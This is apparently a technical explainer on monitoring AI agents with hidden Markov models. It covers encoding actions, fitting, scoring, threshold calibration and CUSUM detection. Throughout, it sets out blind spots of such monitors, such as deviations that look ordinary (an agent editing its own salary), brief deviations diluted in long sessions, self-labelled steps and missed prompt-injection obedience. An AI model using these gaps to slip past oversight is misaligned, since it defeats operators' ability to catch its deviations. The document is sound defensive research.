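# Detecting an AI agent's deviations with a hidden Markov model of its ordinary behaviour

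## How a hidden Markov model scores an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. At each step it may read a file, run a command, query a database or send a message. One way to monitor an agent is anomaly detection, in which the operator (whoever runs the agent) fits a statistical model to records of the agent's ordinary behaviour, then inspects the runs to which the model assigns a low probability. The hidden Markov model (HMM), one of the older models available for this, treats a sequence of visible events as the product of an underlying condition that changes from step to step and is not directly observed. *Hidden Markov Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), traces the model to work by Leonard Baum and colleagues in the 1960s. Nobody appears to have published a trial of an HMM fitted to the ordinary records of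 language-model agents, so the evidence on whether it would work comes from theory, older trials on computer programs and their users, and related detectors that researchers have run on agents.

An HMM can be fitted to records of ordinary behaviour alone, whereas a conventional classifier also needs examples of misbehaviour. Ordinary records accumulate as the agent runs, but records of misbehaviour are scarce. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in agent runs, lists the lack of datasets that contrast normal with anomalous runs as the first obstacle, and it created its own anomalies by corrupting good runs. Someone with limited time still has to read the HMM's alerts, so the model needs to catch real misbehaviour without flagging too many harmless sessions.

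A session is one complete run of an agent on a task, and its trace is the record of the agent's actions and their results. A deviation is behaviour outside what the operator authorised or intended. An unusual session may stay within those limits, and a deviation may look ordinary.

In an invented example, a monitor checks 10,000 sessions in a day, 10 of which contain a deviation. It raises an alert on 8 of those 10 and on 100 of the other 9,990. Its detection rate, the share of deviating sessions that raise an alert, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary sessions that raise an alert, is about 1%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 8 out of 108, or about 7%, so a reviewer opens 13 or 14 sessions for each real deviation it catches. Research papers often report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deviating session scores higher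 than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC does not depend on how rare deviations are, it is convenient for comparing detectors but nearly useless for predicting a reviewer's workload.

### From a trace to symbols

The basic HMM works on sequences of symbols from a short, fixed list. A trace contains command lines, file contents, error messages and the text of emails, so someone has to reduce each step to a category before fitting the model.

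Categorising actions by tool name may be enough for some agents, but it fails when one tool serves many purposes. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, studied 143,209 runs of coding agents and found that how a model edits files depends heavily on its harness, the software that surrounds the model and supplies its tools. Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its recognised edits with a built-in editing tool in one harness, but 37.0% in a second, generic harness. In the generic harness, GPT-5.5 made 69.0% of its edits through short Python scripts. If tool names were the symbols, those scripted edits would have the same symbol, "shell command", as file reads and test runs.

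Their remedy is a set of rules that sorts each action by what it does into ten categories, such as search, file reading, file mutation and test execution. To check the rules, they asked six language models to label 500 actions and kept the labels on which at least five agreed. The rules matched 82.4% of these labels. More than one in six of the symbols the HMM receives may therefore be wrong, though the reference labels came from a vote among models rather than from human judgement.

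Other researchers have used coarser or finer categories. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses six categories based on intent, so a raw text search typed at the command line and a harness's own code-search tool both count as exploration. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 13 and includes the outcome in the symbol, so an edit that causes a syntax error gets a different symbol from a clean edit. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) combines the type of action with its target and a label for its effect, such as "failed" or "reverted".

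At the coarse end is a four-letter code that Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, proposed by analogy with the four bases of DNA. The letters are X for explore, E for execute, P for plan and V for verify. A program applies the rules in order of priority:

- A step is V if it reads back something the agent recently wrote, retries a tool straight after an error, or runs a test or compile command after a write.
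- Failing that, it is X if it reads or searches something the agent has not yet opened.
- P marks reasoning and re-planning. Tool calls alone do not reliably reveal these, so the language model labels such steps itself.
- Everything else is E.

A session in which the agent lists a directory, reads a file, writes a fix and runs the tests becomes X-X-E-V. Deng coded 347 sessions from one deployed system this way, 3,015 steps in all, of which 46.6% were X, 37.5% E, 12.6% P and only 3.3% V. Two features of the code matter for monitoring. The agent assigns the letter P itself, so it writes part of its own record. The letter E covers actions as different as overwriting a draft, deleting a directory and posting customer data to an outside service.

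That second problem affects every encoding of this kind to some degree. For example, "send message" omits the recipient, and "read file" omits which file was read. Even the full trace often doesn't show whether the user asked for the action.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) gives some idea of how much worse detection is without the text of tool arguments and responses. Zavrak trained classifiers on labelled sessions, 605 ordinary and 3,797 under attack, and tested them on tasks absent from the training data. The AUROC was 0.640 with tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments, plus information about which calls were neighbours. It was 0.917 with the text of the arguments and responses in their place. Most of the attacks worked by falsifying arguments and responses, so the gap should be smaller for deviations that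 change which tools the agent calls. However, these classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled attacks, whereas an HMM of ordinary behaviour is fitted only to ordinary sessions. Swapping a single argument was hard to detect even with the text available. In one test run, the classifier caught 36.8% of the 57 sessions where the attacker had altered only the tool's input, compared with 86.9% of those where the attacker had altered both input and output.

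Some traces lack the content that an encoding would use. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used open standard for logging software, makes message content that includes tool-call arguments an opt-in field. An operator who kept the defaults may have a year of traces that don't record recipients.

Encoders can also discard repetition. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) codes the steps of a model's reasoning into eight symbols, then derives a second version of each sequence with adjacent repeats merged. Merging makes sense for studying how a model moves between stages, but in a monitor it would reduce three hundred consecutive outgoing messages to one.

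### The model and how to fit it

In an HMM, the agent is in one of a small number of states at each step. The operator does not observe the state, only a symbol that the state produces at random with fixed probabilities. Three sets of numbers define the model. The initial probabilities give the chance of starting in each state. The transition probabilities give the chance of moving from each state to any other, or staying in the same one, at the next step. The emission probabilities give the chance of each symbol in each state.

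To keep the arithmetic simple, the model assumes that the next state depends only on the present one and that each symbol depends only on the state that emits it. Real agents break both assumptions to some extent, so the model can assign a low probability to ordinary sessions.

Here is a toy model with two states and three symbols. The numbers are invented.

| | Exploring | Changing |
|---|---|---|
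| Start in this state | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Next state is exploring | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Next state is changing | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Emit "read" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Emit "edit" | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Emit "send" | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The operator has to estimate these probabilities from ordinary traces. If the states were visible, the operator could count, for example, what share of the agent's exploring steps were reads. Because the states are hidden, the standard method, the Baum-Welch algorithm, uses fractional counts. It starts with a guess at all the probabilities and uses it to work out how likely each state was at each step, given the whole trace. In the sequence "read, edit, read", the table above makes it 61% likely that the agent was changing things at the edit and 39% likely that it was exploring, so the edit adds 0.61 to the count of edits made while changing things and 0.39 to the count made while exploring.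 The algorithm counts transitions in the same way. It then divides the totals to get new probabilities, and repeats the process with those until they barely change.

Baum-Welch settles at a local optimum, which may not be the best one. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the starting guess matters a great deal in practice, so it is sensible to run the fit from several starting points and keep the result that gives the traces the highest probability. The operator chooses the number of states and what to call them. Baum-Welch returns only numbered states, and a person adds a name such as "exploring" after looking at the emission probabilities. None of the states stands for "deviating", because the model can't learn from the data what a deviation looks like.

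A symbol that never occurs in the fitting data gets an emission probability of zero in every state. Any later session that contains it has probability zero, even if the symbol represents a harmless new tool. To prevent this, modellers usually reserve a small probability for unseen symbols.

A longer symbol list also means that fitting the model takes more data. With N states and M symbols, there are (N − 1) + N(N − 1) + N(M − 1) free parameters to estimate. Ten states and Deng's four letters give 129. One of Zavrak's datasets contains 2,084 different tools, and ten states with a symbol for each tool would give 20,929, about seven times the number of steps in all of Deng's traces. Grouping actions under fewer symbols loses information, but there may not be enough data to fit a model that uses it.

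### Scoring two short sessions

To score a session one needs its probability under the fitted model. Since the states are unknown, that probability is a sum over every path of states that could have produced the symbols. Three steps and two states make eight paths. Fifty steps and ten states make 10⁵⁰, and the forward algorithm avoids listing them by adding up as it goes. Write αₜ(j) for the probability of having produced the first t symbols and being in state j at step t. With initial probabilities π, transition probabilities a, emission probabilities b and symbols o, the rule is:

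α₁(j) = πⱼ · bⱼ(o₁)

αₜ(j) = [ Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) · aᵢⱼ ] · bⱼ(oₜ)

The probability of the whole session is the sum of the final α values over all states. Computing it takes about N² multiplications per step, or about 5,000 for a session with fifty steps and ten states.

For "read, edit, read" the first step gives 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 for exploring and 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 for changing. At the second step the value for changing is (0.64 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.6) × 0.70 = 0.1512. The rest follows in the same way:

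| Session | Step | Symbol | α, exploring | α, changing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | read | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.6800 |
| A | 2 | edit | 0.0696 | 0.1512 | 0.2208 |
| A | 3 | read | 0.0874 | 0.0223 | 0.1097 |
| B | 1 | send | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.0600 |
| B | 2 | send | 0.001800 | 0.002400 | 0.004200 |
| B | 3 | send | 0.000111 | 0.000198 | 0.000309 |

Session A has probability 0.1097 and session B has probability 0.000309. The anomaly score is minus the natural logarithm of a session's probability, divided by its number of steps, which gives 0.74 for A and 2.69 for B. A higher score means a less expected session, and the operator raises an alert on any session that scores at or above some threshold.

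Dividing each sum in the table by the sum before it gives the probability of the latest symbol given all the earlier ones. In session A, the edit had a probability of 0.2208 / 0.6800, or about 0.32, and was the least expected of the three steps. In session B, every send had a probability of 0.06 or 0.07. The session's score is the average surprise per step, so a reviewer can find the steps that raised it, and a monitor can update it while the agent is still working.

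An agent asked to send three invitations would produce session B. An agent that read a payroll file, edited its own salary and reread the file to check the change would produce session A, and would score 0.74, the same as any other session that consists of a read, an edit and a read.

### Why the score is divided by length

Every extra step multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long sessions are improbable simply because they are long. Session B's score is 8.08 before it is divided by the number of steps. An ordinary session that averages 0.74 a step exceeds that total at its eleventh step, so a monitor that used the raw total would mostly flag the longest sessions.

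Real sessions vary enough in length for this to matter. Deng's sessions averaged 8.7 steps, and the longest ran past 44. Badertdinov and Golubev report that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions at the lowest reasoning effort setting and 54.4 at the highest, with the same harness and the same 110 tasks.

Dividing by the number of steps makes a brief deviation in a long session hard to detect. If a session contains three sends and its other 37 steps average 0.74, its score rises only to about 0.88. Very short sessions can score too high because they have few steps over which to average out a surprising action. A session with a single send scores 2.81, which is higher than the score for three sends in a row.

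### Chains, automata and neural predictors

A plain Markov chain is the model closest to an HMM, but it has no hidden states and predicts each symbol from the one before. Deng's transition table is one such chain. In it, E is followed by E 68.0% of the time, X by X 57.2% of the time, and E by V only 2.1% of the time. The last step of the tidy session X-X-E-V therefore has a surprise of 3.86, higher than any step in the toy example, because this agent hardly ever checked its work straight after executing. Yet all 20 of Deng's sessions that contained an E followed by a V succeeded. The sample is small, but it shows how a score for rarity can flag good conduct.

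Unlike a plain Markov chain, an HMM keeps some memory of earlier steps in its state probabilities. In the toy model, the probability that the next symbol is "read" is 0.53 after three reads and a send, and 0.49 after three edits and a send. A plain chain gives the same probability in both cases because the last symbol is the same. The difference is small here because the model switches often between its two states, and it grows when an agent stays in one phase for a long time. A chain can get more memory by conditioning on the last two or three symbols, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Deng estimates that two-letter patterns need about 300 traces for reliable statistics and four-letter patterns about 5,000.

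An ordinary automaton is a list of states and permitted moves. It either accepts or rejects a session, so reviewers cannot sort the rejected sessions by how odd they are. Kallmeyer's lecture slides, *Hidden Markov Models* (2016), define an HMM as a weighted finite-state automaton whose states emit outputs. If some of the weights are zero, an HMM can also reject sessions outright.

Neural next-event models predict each step from as much of the history as they can take in, rather than from a small set of states. This is closer to how language-model agents work. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents, defines an agent's behaviour as a policy that maps the history of its interactions to its next action, and that history can include a sentence the agent read forty steps ago. The anomaly score from a neural next-event model is still the average surprise per step. Other neural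 detectors compute something different from the sequence. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), for instance, uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, with its own training objective.

If agents behaved like HMMs, a neural model would predict their actions nearly as well as an HMM would. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) reports that language models, given enough of a sequence generated by an HMM, predicted what came next with accuracy that approached the theoretical optimum across a wide range of HMMs. An HMM with a handful of states cannot match a neural model when the behaviour depends on a detail from much earlier in the session. However, it can be fitted to a few hundred sessions if the symbol list is short, it takes almost no compute to run, and a reviewer who doubts an alert can read every probability behind it.

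## Setting the log-likelihood threshold for an alert

A fitted HMM gives every session an anomaly score, and the operator must decide how high a score must be before someone reads the session. The operator can set the threshold using the scores of real ordinary sessions, the scores of sessions the model generates, or the work alerts create and the time reviewers have.

### Calibrating on ordinary sessions

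The most direct method is to score a calibration set, a batch of ordinary sessions that the operator kept out of model fitting. An operator who can tolerate a 1% false-alarm rate sets the threshold at about the score that the top 1% of these sessions reach. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses this method for a detector of failed agent runs, with the threshold set at the score that 10% of successful runs would exceed.

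With few calibration sessions, the top 1% is a rough estimate. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error rates to the output of any model, corrects for this by ranking the new session among the calibration sessions. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula for the conformal p-value. With n calibration sessions, it is:

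p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alert if p is no greater than the false-alarm rate the operator has chosen. If 4 of 999 calibration sessions score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, which triggers an alert at a 1% rate but not at a 0.1% rate.

This works because an ordinary new session is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top 1% at most 1% of the time. The argument doesn't depend on the HMM, so a badly fitted model doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, though it does make the monitor miss more deviations.

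The argument requires the sessions to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Calibration sessions from coding tasks are not exchangeable with new sessions in which the agent answers customers' emails, and an update to the agent can also break exchangeability. Repeated attempts at the same task are another problem, because a calibration set with 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks contains 1,000 sessions but may provide little more information about new tasks than 50 sessions would.

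With n calibration sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% false-alarm rate needs at least 999 sessions. With fewer, every p-value is above 0.1% and the monitor never raises an alert. Naagarajan and Streif had 64 successful runs in their main test, so a conformal threshold based on those runs could not be set for a false-alarm rate below 1/65, or about 1.5%.

Even with 999 calibration sessions, the false-alarm rate matches the target only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an operator has just one calibration set, and an unlucky one keeps the false-alarm rate too high for as long as it is in use. With 999 independent sessions, no ties and a 0.1% target, the monitor alerts on any session that scores above the highest calibration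 score. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 0.1% is then 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%, and the chance that it exceeds 0.3% is 5%.

An operator who wants more assurance needs more sessions. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the target rate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. For 95% confidence, this is 59 independent sessions at a 5% rate and 2,995 at 0.1%. One of Gao's tests, on a benchmark for web agents, had only 23 independent ordinary cases to calibrate on, too few for even a 10% rate.

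Tied scores can stop a monitor from raising any alerts. With three symbols there are only 27 possible three-step sequences, so many sessions share the same score. Suppose the sequence with the highest score makes up 2% of ordinary three-step sessions, and the operator tolerates a 1% false-alarm rate among them. The threshold must then be above that score, so no three-step session can reach it. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a paper on early warning of agent failures, reports a similar outcome in 25 of 48 monitor runs, which raised no alert on any test session when false alarms were limited to 10%. This happened because the monitor sorted sessions into a few risk levels and too many successful calibration sessions reached the top one.

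The calibration set may also contain deviations that nobody noticed, a problem that *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) addresses. If one session in a thousand contains a deviation, a random batch of 999 has a 63% chance of including at least one. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the highest score in that batch sets the threshold, so a single high-scoring deviation could cause the detector to miss every later deviation that scores lower. Reading the few highest-scoring calibration sessions before using them is an easy precaution.

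### Why fitting sessions cannot set the threshold

Baum-Welch sets the model's probabilities to make the fitting sessions as likely as it can, so those sessions have lower negative log-likelihoods than new sessions of the same kind. A threshold based on them would be too low and cause too many false alarms.

As an extreme case, suppose the operator fits a three-state HMM to the single session "read, edit, read". The best possible fit passes through the states in order, and each state emits its one symbol with certainty. The fitting session then has probability 1 and an anomaly score of 0, while every other three-step session has probability 0. With hundreds of sessions and a short symbol list, the overfitting is much smaller, but it grows with the number of parameters.

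The threshold can also be wrong if the operator uses the calibration set to design the model. An operator who tries 5, 10 and 20 states and keeps the version with the fewest alerts on the calibration set has in effect fitted the model to that set, and needs fresh sessions to set the threshold.

When ordinary sessions are scarce, splitting them leaves few for either fitting or calibration. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe an alternative that divides the sessions into, say, ten parts and fits the model ten times, leaving out a different part each time. Each fitted model then scores the part left out of its fitting. This uses every session for both fitting and calibration, but loses the exact guarantee of a clean split. Naagarajan and Streif left out one run at a time, scoring each successful run against a reference that excluded it.

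### Simulating sessions from the model

An HMM can generate sessions as well as score them. A program draws a starting state, then repeatedly emits a symbol and moves to the next state. The basic model has no rule for when a session ends, so the program takes session lengths from real traces. The operator can generate a million sessions this way, score them all and set the threshold at the score that 0.1% or 0.01% of them reach. This takes minutes of computing, whereas a conformal threshold at 0.01% would need 9,999 real sessions.

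The false-alarm rate estimated by simulation is correct only if the agent behaves like the model. In the two-state example, "send, send, send" is the least likely three-step session, with a probability of 0.03%. A threshold set by simulation could therefore flag only this session, with a predicted false-alarm rate of 0.03%. If users in fact ask for three invitations in 1% of three-step sessions, the actual rate is more than 30 times the predicted one.

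Simulation is safer for checking the model than for setting the threshold. If real calibration sessions get high scores much more often than simulated ones, the model does not accurately represent the variety in ordinary behaviour.

### How rare deviations lower precision

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alerts, because ordinary sessions vastly outnumber deviating ones. If π is the prevalence (the share of sessions that contain a deviation), D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

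precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

With 10,000 sessions, 10 deviations and a detection rate of 80%, as before, the monitor raises 8 true alerts whatever the false-alarm rate, so precision depends on the number of false alerts. The table also gives the smallest calibration set that could support each false-alarm rate, on average and with 95% confidence.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Precision | Calibration sessions, on average | Calibration sessions, 95% confidence |
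|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 7% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 44% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 89% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

If only one of the 10,000 sessions contained a deviation, precision at a 0.01% false-alarm rate would fall from 89% to 44%.

Axelsson examined this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduced that share to 58%, so the false-alarm rate mattered far more. Axelsson also doubted that anyone would keep reading the alerts if half of them were false. He had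 no experiments on security staff, so he based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

False alerts seem to be common in agent monitoring too. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alerts from mainstream agent-safety monitors were for safe runs. That share would be higher in a deployment where unsafe runs were rarer than in the test data.

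The table assumes a fixed detection rate of 80%, which is optimistic. A stricter threshold misses more deviations, sometimes all of them. One of Gao's monitors used a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. An AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more alerts than reviewers could handle, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still fail at the threshold the operator has to use.

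### Working from a cost or an alert budget

Instead of choosing a false-alarm rate, an operator can set the threshold by comparing the cost of reviewing a session with the money saved by catching a deviation. Suppose a review costs $20 and catching a deviation saves $5,000 on average. An alert is then worth reading if there is more than a 1 in 250 chance that it is real, so reviewing alerts would be worthwhile even at the 7% precision in the table. The best threshold is the score at which that chance is exactly 1 in 250. To find it, the operator has to know how common deviations are and what scores they get. Ordinary sessions alone don't provide this information, so the operator usually needs a collection of known deviations.

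An alert budget requires less information, because no calibration set is necessary. If reviewers can read 50 sessions a day, they read the 50 with the highest scores, so their workload is predictable. However, they get 50 alerts even on a day with no deviations, and on a day with 200 deviations they see at most a quarter of them. This method also requires waiting until the end of the day. A monitor that has to alert immediately can set its threshold at the score that would have produced 50 alerts a day recently, but the daily number will then vary.

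The operator can also limit the share of alerts that are false to a tolerated level, q. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the day's m conformal p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and raises alerts on the k sessions with the smallest p-values.

With 10,000 sessions a day, q at 50% and 999 calibration sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which passes only if k is at least 20, so the procedure raises either no alerts or at least 20. To raise any, it needs at least 20 sessions that score above every calibration session, or 40 that at most one calibration session equals or exceeds, and so on in steps of 20. In the running example, about 10 ordinary sessions and at most 8 deviations would score above every calibration session, for a total of about 18. Each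 further step requires 20 more sessions but adds only about 10 ordinary ones, so reviewers would often see no alerts. A larger calibration set would solve this by allowing smaller p-values.

### False alarms per step and per session

To stop an agent in time, a monitor has to compare a score with the threshold after every step, and each comparison can raise a false alarm. If every ordinary step has an independent 0.1% chance of raising one, the probability of at least one in a 200-step session is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. To reduce that to 0.1% per session, the rate per step would have to be about 0.0005%.

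Neighbouring steps are rarely independent. Gao shows that, without independence, the false-alarm rate per session can be anywhere from the rate per step to that rate multiplied by the number of steps, which here is 0.1% to 20%. More data on individual steps would not narrow this range, because the rate per session depends on how false alarms cluster within sessions.

Calibrating on overlapping pieces of a session can also give the wrong false-alarm rate for the pieces themselves. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor scores 30-cycle windows of sensor data, each sharing 29 cycles with the next, and compares each new prediction with those it recently accepted. A threshold meant to flag 5% of the windows from unattacked machines flagged 14% of them. When the monitor rejected a window, its record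 of the machine went out of date, so it could reject the following windows too. Calibrating on whole machine histories reduced the rate to 2.7%.

The simplest solution for an agent monitor is to use one number per session, the highest score the monitor reaches at any step. The operator runs the monitor over each calibration session exactly as it would run live, records the highest score, and calculates the conformal p-value from these scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines a false alarm in the matching way, as an alert at any point in a safe sequence. The 999 calibration sessions needed for a 0.1% false-alarm rate must then be complete sessions.

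A single fixed threshold works poorly for a running average, which fluctuates at the start of a session. In the two-state model, a session that opens with a send scores 2.81 after one step. A threshold high enough to avoid an alert there would be too high for step 50. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a monitor for robots. It subtracts the typical score at each step and divides by the typical spread before taking the highest value, so its threshold changes over the course of the task. Its guarantee covers only the first unnecessary intervention in a task and does not extend to the share of real failures the monitor catches.

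### Windows and cumulative sums

A short deviation stands out more if the monitor averages over only the latest steps. In the earlier session of three sends and 37 unremarkable steps, the score over a ten-step window is about 1.3 at the third send, compared with 0.88 over the whole session. A shorter window would give a higher score, but a single odd step in an ordinary session would also raise the score more. The operator has to choose the window length without knowing how long a deviation will last.

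The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids that choice. It keeps a running total of the evidence that behaviour has changed, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[ f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ) ])

Here f₀(xₜ) is the probability of the latest symbol under ordinary behaviour and f₁(xₜ) is its probability under the deviation. The monitor raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold b.

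A simple example ignores the hidden states and treats steps as independent. In the long run, the two-state model produces 54% reads, 39% edits and 7% sends. Suppose the deviation is mass mailing, in which half the steps are sends, a quarter are reads and a quarter are edits. Each send then adds 1.95 to the total, each read subtracts 0.78 and each edit subtracts 0.43. The total stays near zero during ordinary work and rises quickly during a run of sends.

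Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, state the classical results for this procedure. If the threshold b is log γ, the average number of steps before a false alarm is at least γ. The average delay before the procedure detects a real change is approximately log γ divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average amount each step adds to the total during the deviation. In the mass-mailing example, that average is 0.67.

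If γ, the minimum average number of steps between false alarms, is set to 10,000, the threshold b is 9.2 and the average detection delay is about 14 steps, although five sends in a row would trigger an alert. A deployment that runs 10,000 sessions of 50 steps a day, or half a million steps, could then produce up to about 50 false alarms a day. Raising γ to 500,000 would reduce that to about one a day and increase the average delay to only about 20 steps. This is a good trade if the agent sends hundreds of emails, but it doesn't help if the deviation is a single email containing the customer database.

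These results assume that steps are independent and that both f₀ and f₁ are known. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a language model's reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence. Xu, He and colleagues could estimate both f₀ and f₁ because their data contained both phases. An operator with only ordinary sessions can estimate f₀ but has no data for f₁.

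A common-sense substitute is to add up each step's surprise minus a constant. The surprise is minus the log of the step's probability under the HMM, and the constant has to exceed the average surprise of ordinary behaviour, which is about 0.88 in the two-state model. If the constant is the log of the number of symbols, the total is a log-likelihood ratio that tests the HMM against an agent that picks symbols uniformly at random. The classical bound on false alarms then holds if the HMM is correct, but the formula for the delay applies only to agents that behave in this random way. With any other constant, log γ no longer has its usual meaning as a threshold, and the operator has to calibrate the threshold on the highest total in each ordinary session.

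### Why a low likelihood is an imperfect sign

Among sessions of equal length, the highest anomaly scores go to those whose probability under a random agent is largest relative to their probability under the fitted model. But a misbehaving agent may not look random, because it may be pursuing a goal competently or be stuck.

A stuck agent can score as more normal than a working one. In the two-state model, "read, read, read" has probability 0.249 and an anomaly score of 0.46, compared with 0.74 for the useful session "read, edit, read". If the agent keeps reading the same file, its score settles at 0.51 per step, well below the average of 0.88 for long ordinary sessions. An upper threshold high enough to avoid flagging ordinary work would therefore miss it. A CUSUM on surprise would miss it too, because each read would push the total down, keeping it at zero.

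Failed runs can also look normal. In most of those that Naagarajan and Streif studied, the agent stopped and handed the task back, using ordinary text and tools. And a rare step can be good practice, as Deng's sessions showed.

Schirmer and colleagues monitored a language model's solutions to mathematical problems, using either a separate model trained to check each step or the probabilities the language model had assigned to its own words. With a false-alarm target near 30%, the monitors using the trained checker caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while those using the model's own probabilities caught about half. These were probabilities of words rather than actions, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from improbability alone.

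### Two-sided tests and second models

One way to catch loops is to alert on unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. A session is typical if its score is close to the model's average. Fifty reads in a row is the most probable fifty-step session in the two-state model, but its probability is only about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary fifty-step sessions nearly always contain a mixture of symbols and score much closer to 0.88, so a two-sided test would easily flag the loop. The operator can use each session's distance from the median calibration score as a new score and calculate conformal p-values from it in the usual way.

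The test has to account for session length. A session of three reads scores even lower than one of fifty reads, but under the model a quarter of all three-step sessions consist only of reads. The operator would have to calibrate short and long sessions separately, and at a 0.1% false-alarm rate each group would need its own 999 sessions. Alerts on low scores also count toward the false-alarm rate, so the operator has to raise the threshold for high scores to keep the overall rate the same. Some of the new alerts will be harmless, for example when someone has asked the agent to check a log file every minute.

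Another option is to compare the HMM with a second model and score each session by how much more likely it is under the second model. If both models are correct, this likelihood ratio gives the highest detection rate possible at any given false-alarm rate (the Neyman-Pearson lemma). However, a suitable second model is hard to find. An operator could fit one to known deviations, but examples are scarce, and a model of mass mailing won't detect a loop. The operator could instead write several models by hand, such as one in which the agent repeats its previous action 95% of the time, and use the highest of the ratios. Calibrating the threshold on that highest ratio would control the overall false-alarm rate, but every added model raises the threshold for the others, and an unforeseen deviation may resemble none of them.

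The second model can also describe agents in general, fitted to traces from many deployments. A tool that is rare everywhere then has a low probability under both models, and the two probabilities largely cancel, which removes some false alarms. But the probabilities of a bad habit that all the agents share would also largely cancel, so the detector could miss it.

Neither reply helps with the agent that edits its own salary, because its symbols are the same as those of an authorised edit.

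## False alarms when the model is wrong about stable behaviour

An HMM can be wrong about an agent's ordinary behaviour even when that behaviour is stable, meaning that next month's sessions come from the same distribution as last month's. The model's assumptions may be too simple for the agent (misspecification), or it may have been fitted badly. The effect on reviewers depends largely on how the operator set the threshold.

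### The cost of a wrong model

Errors in the model cause errors in any threshold derived from it. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, the operator wants a 1% false-alarm rate, and the HMM implies that ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. The top 1% of a normal distribution starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the operator sets the threshold 0.233 above the mean score. If the true standard deviation is 0.15, the threshold is only 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, and 6% of ordinary sessions raise an alert.

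A threshold set from held-out sessions, such as the conformal ones described earlier, would be 0.349 above the mean. This would bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%, but the monitor would miss more deviations. If a deviation raises a session's score by 0.30, the monitor would catch 37% of such sessions, compared with 75% if the smaller spread were correct. The table also shows the precision for 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contain a deviation.

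| True standard deviation | Source of threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | model or held-out sessions | 1% | 75% | 7% |
| 0.15 | model | 6% | 67% | 1% |
| 0.15 | held-out sessions | 1% | 37% | 4% |

The model-derived threshold catches more deviations than the held-out one, but only because it produces about 600 false alarms a day instead of the 100 the operator planned for. If the model instead overestimated the standard deviation, at 0.15 when the true value was 0.10, the model-derived threshold would cause almost no false alarms but would catch only 31% of the deviations.

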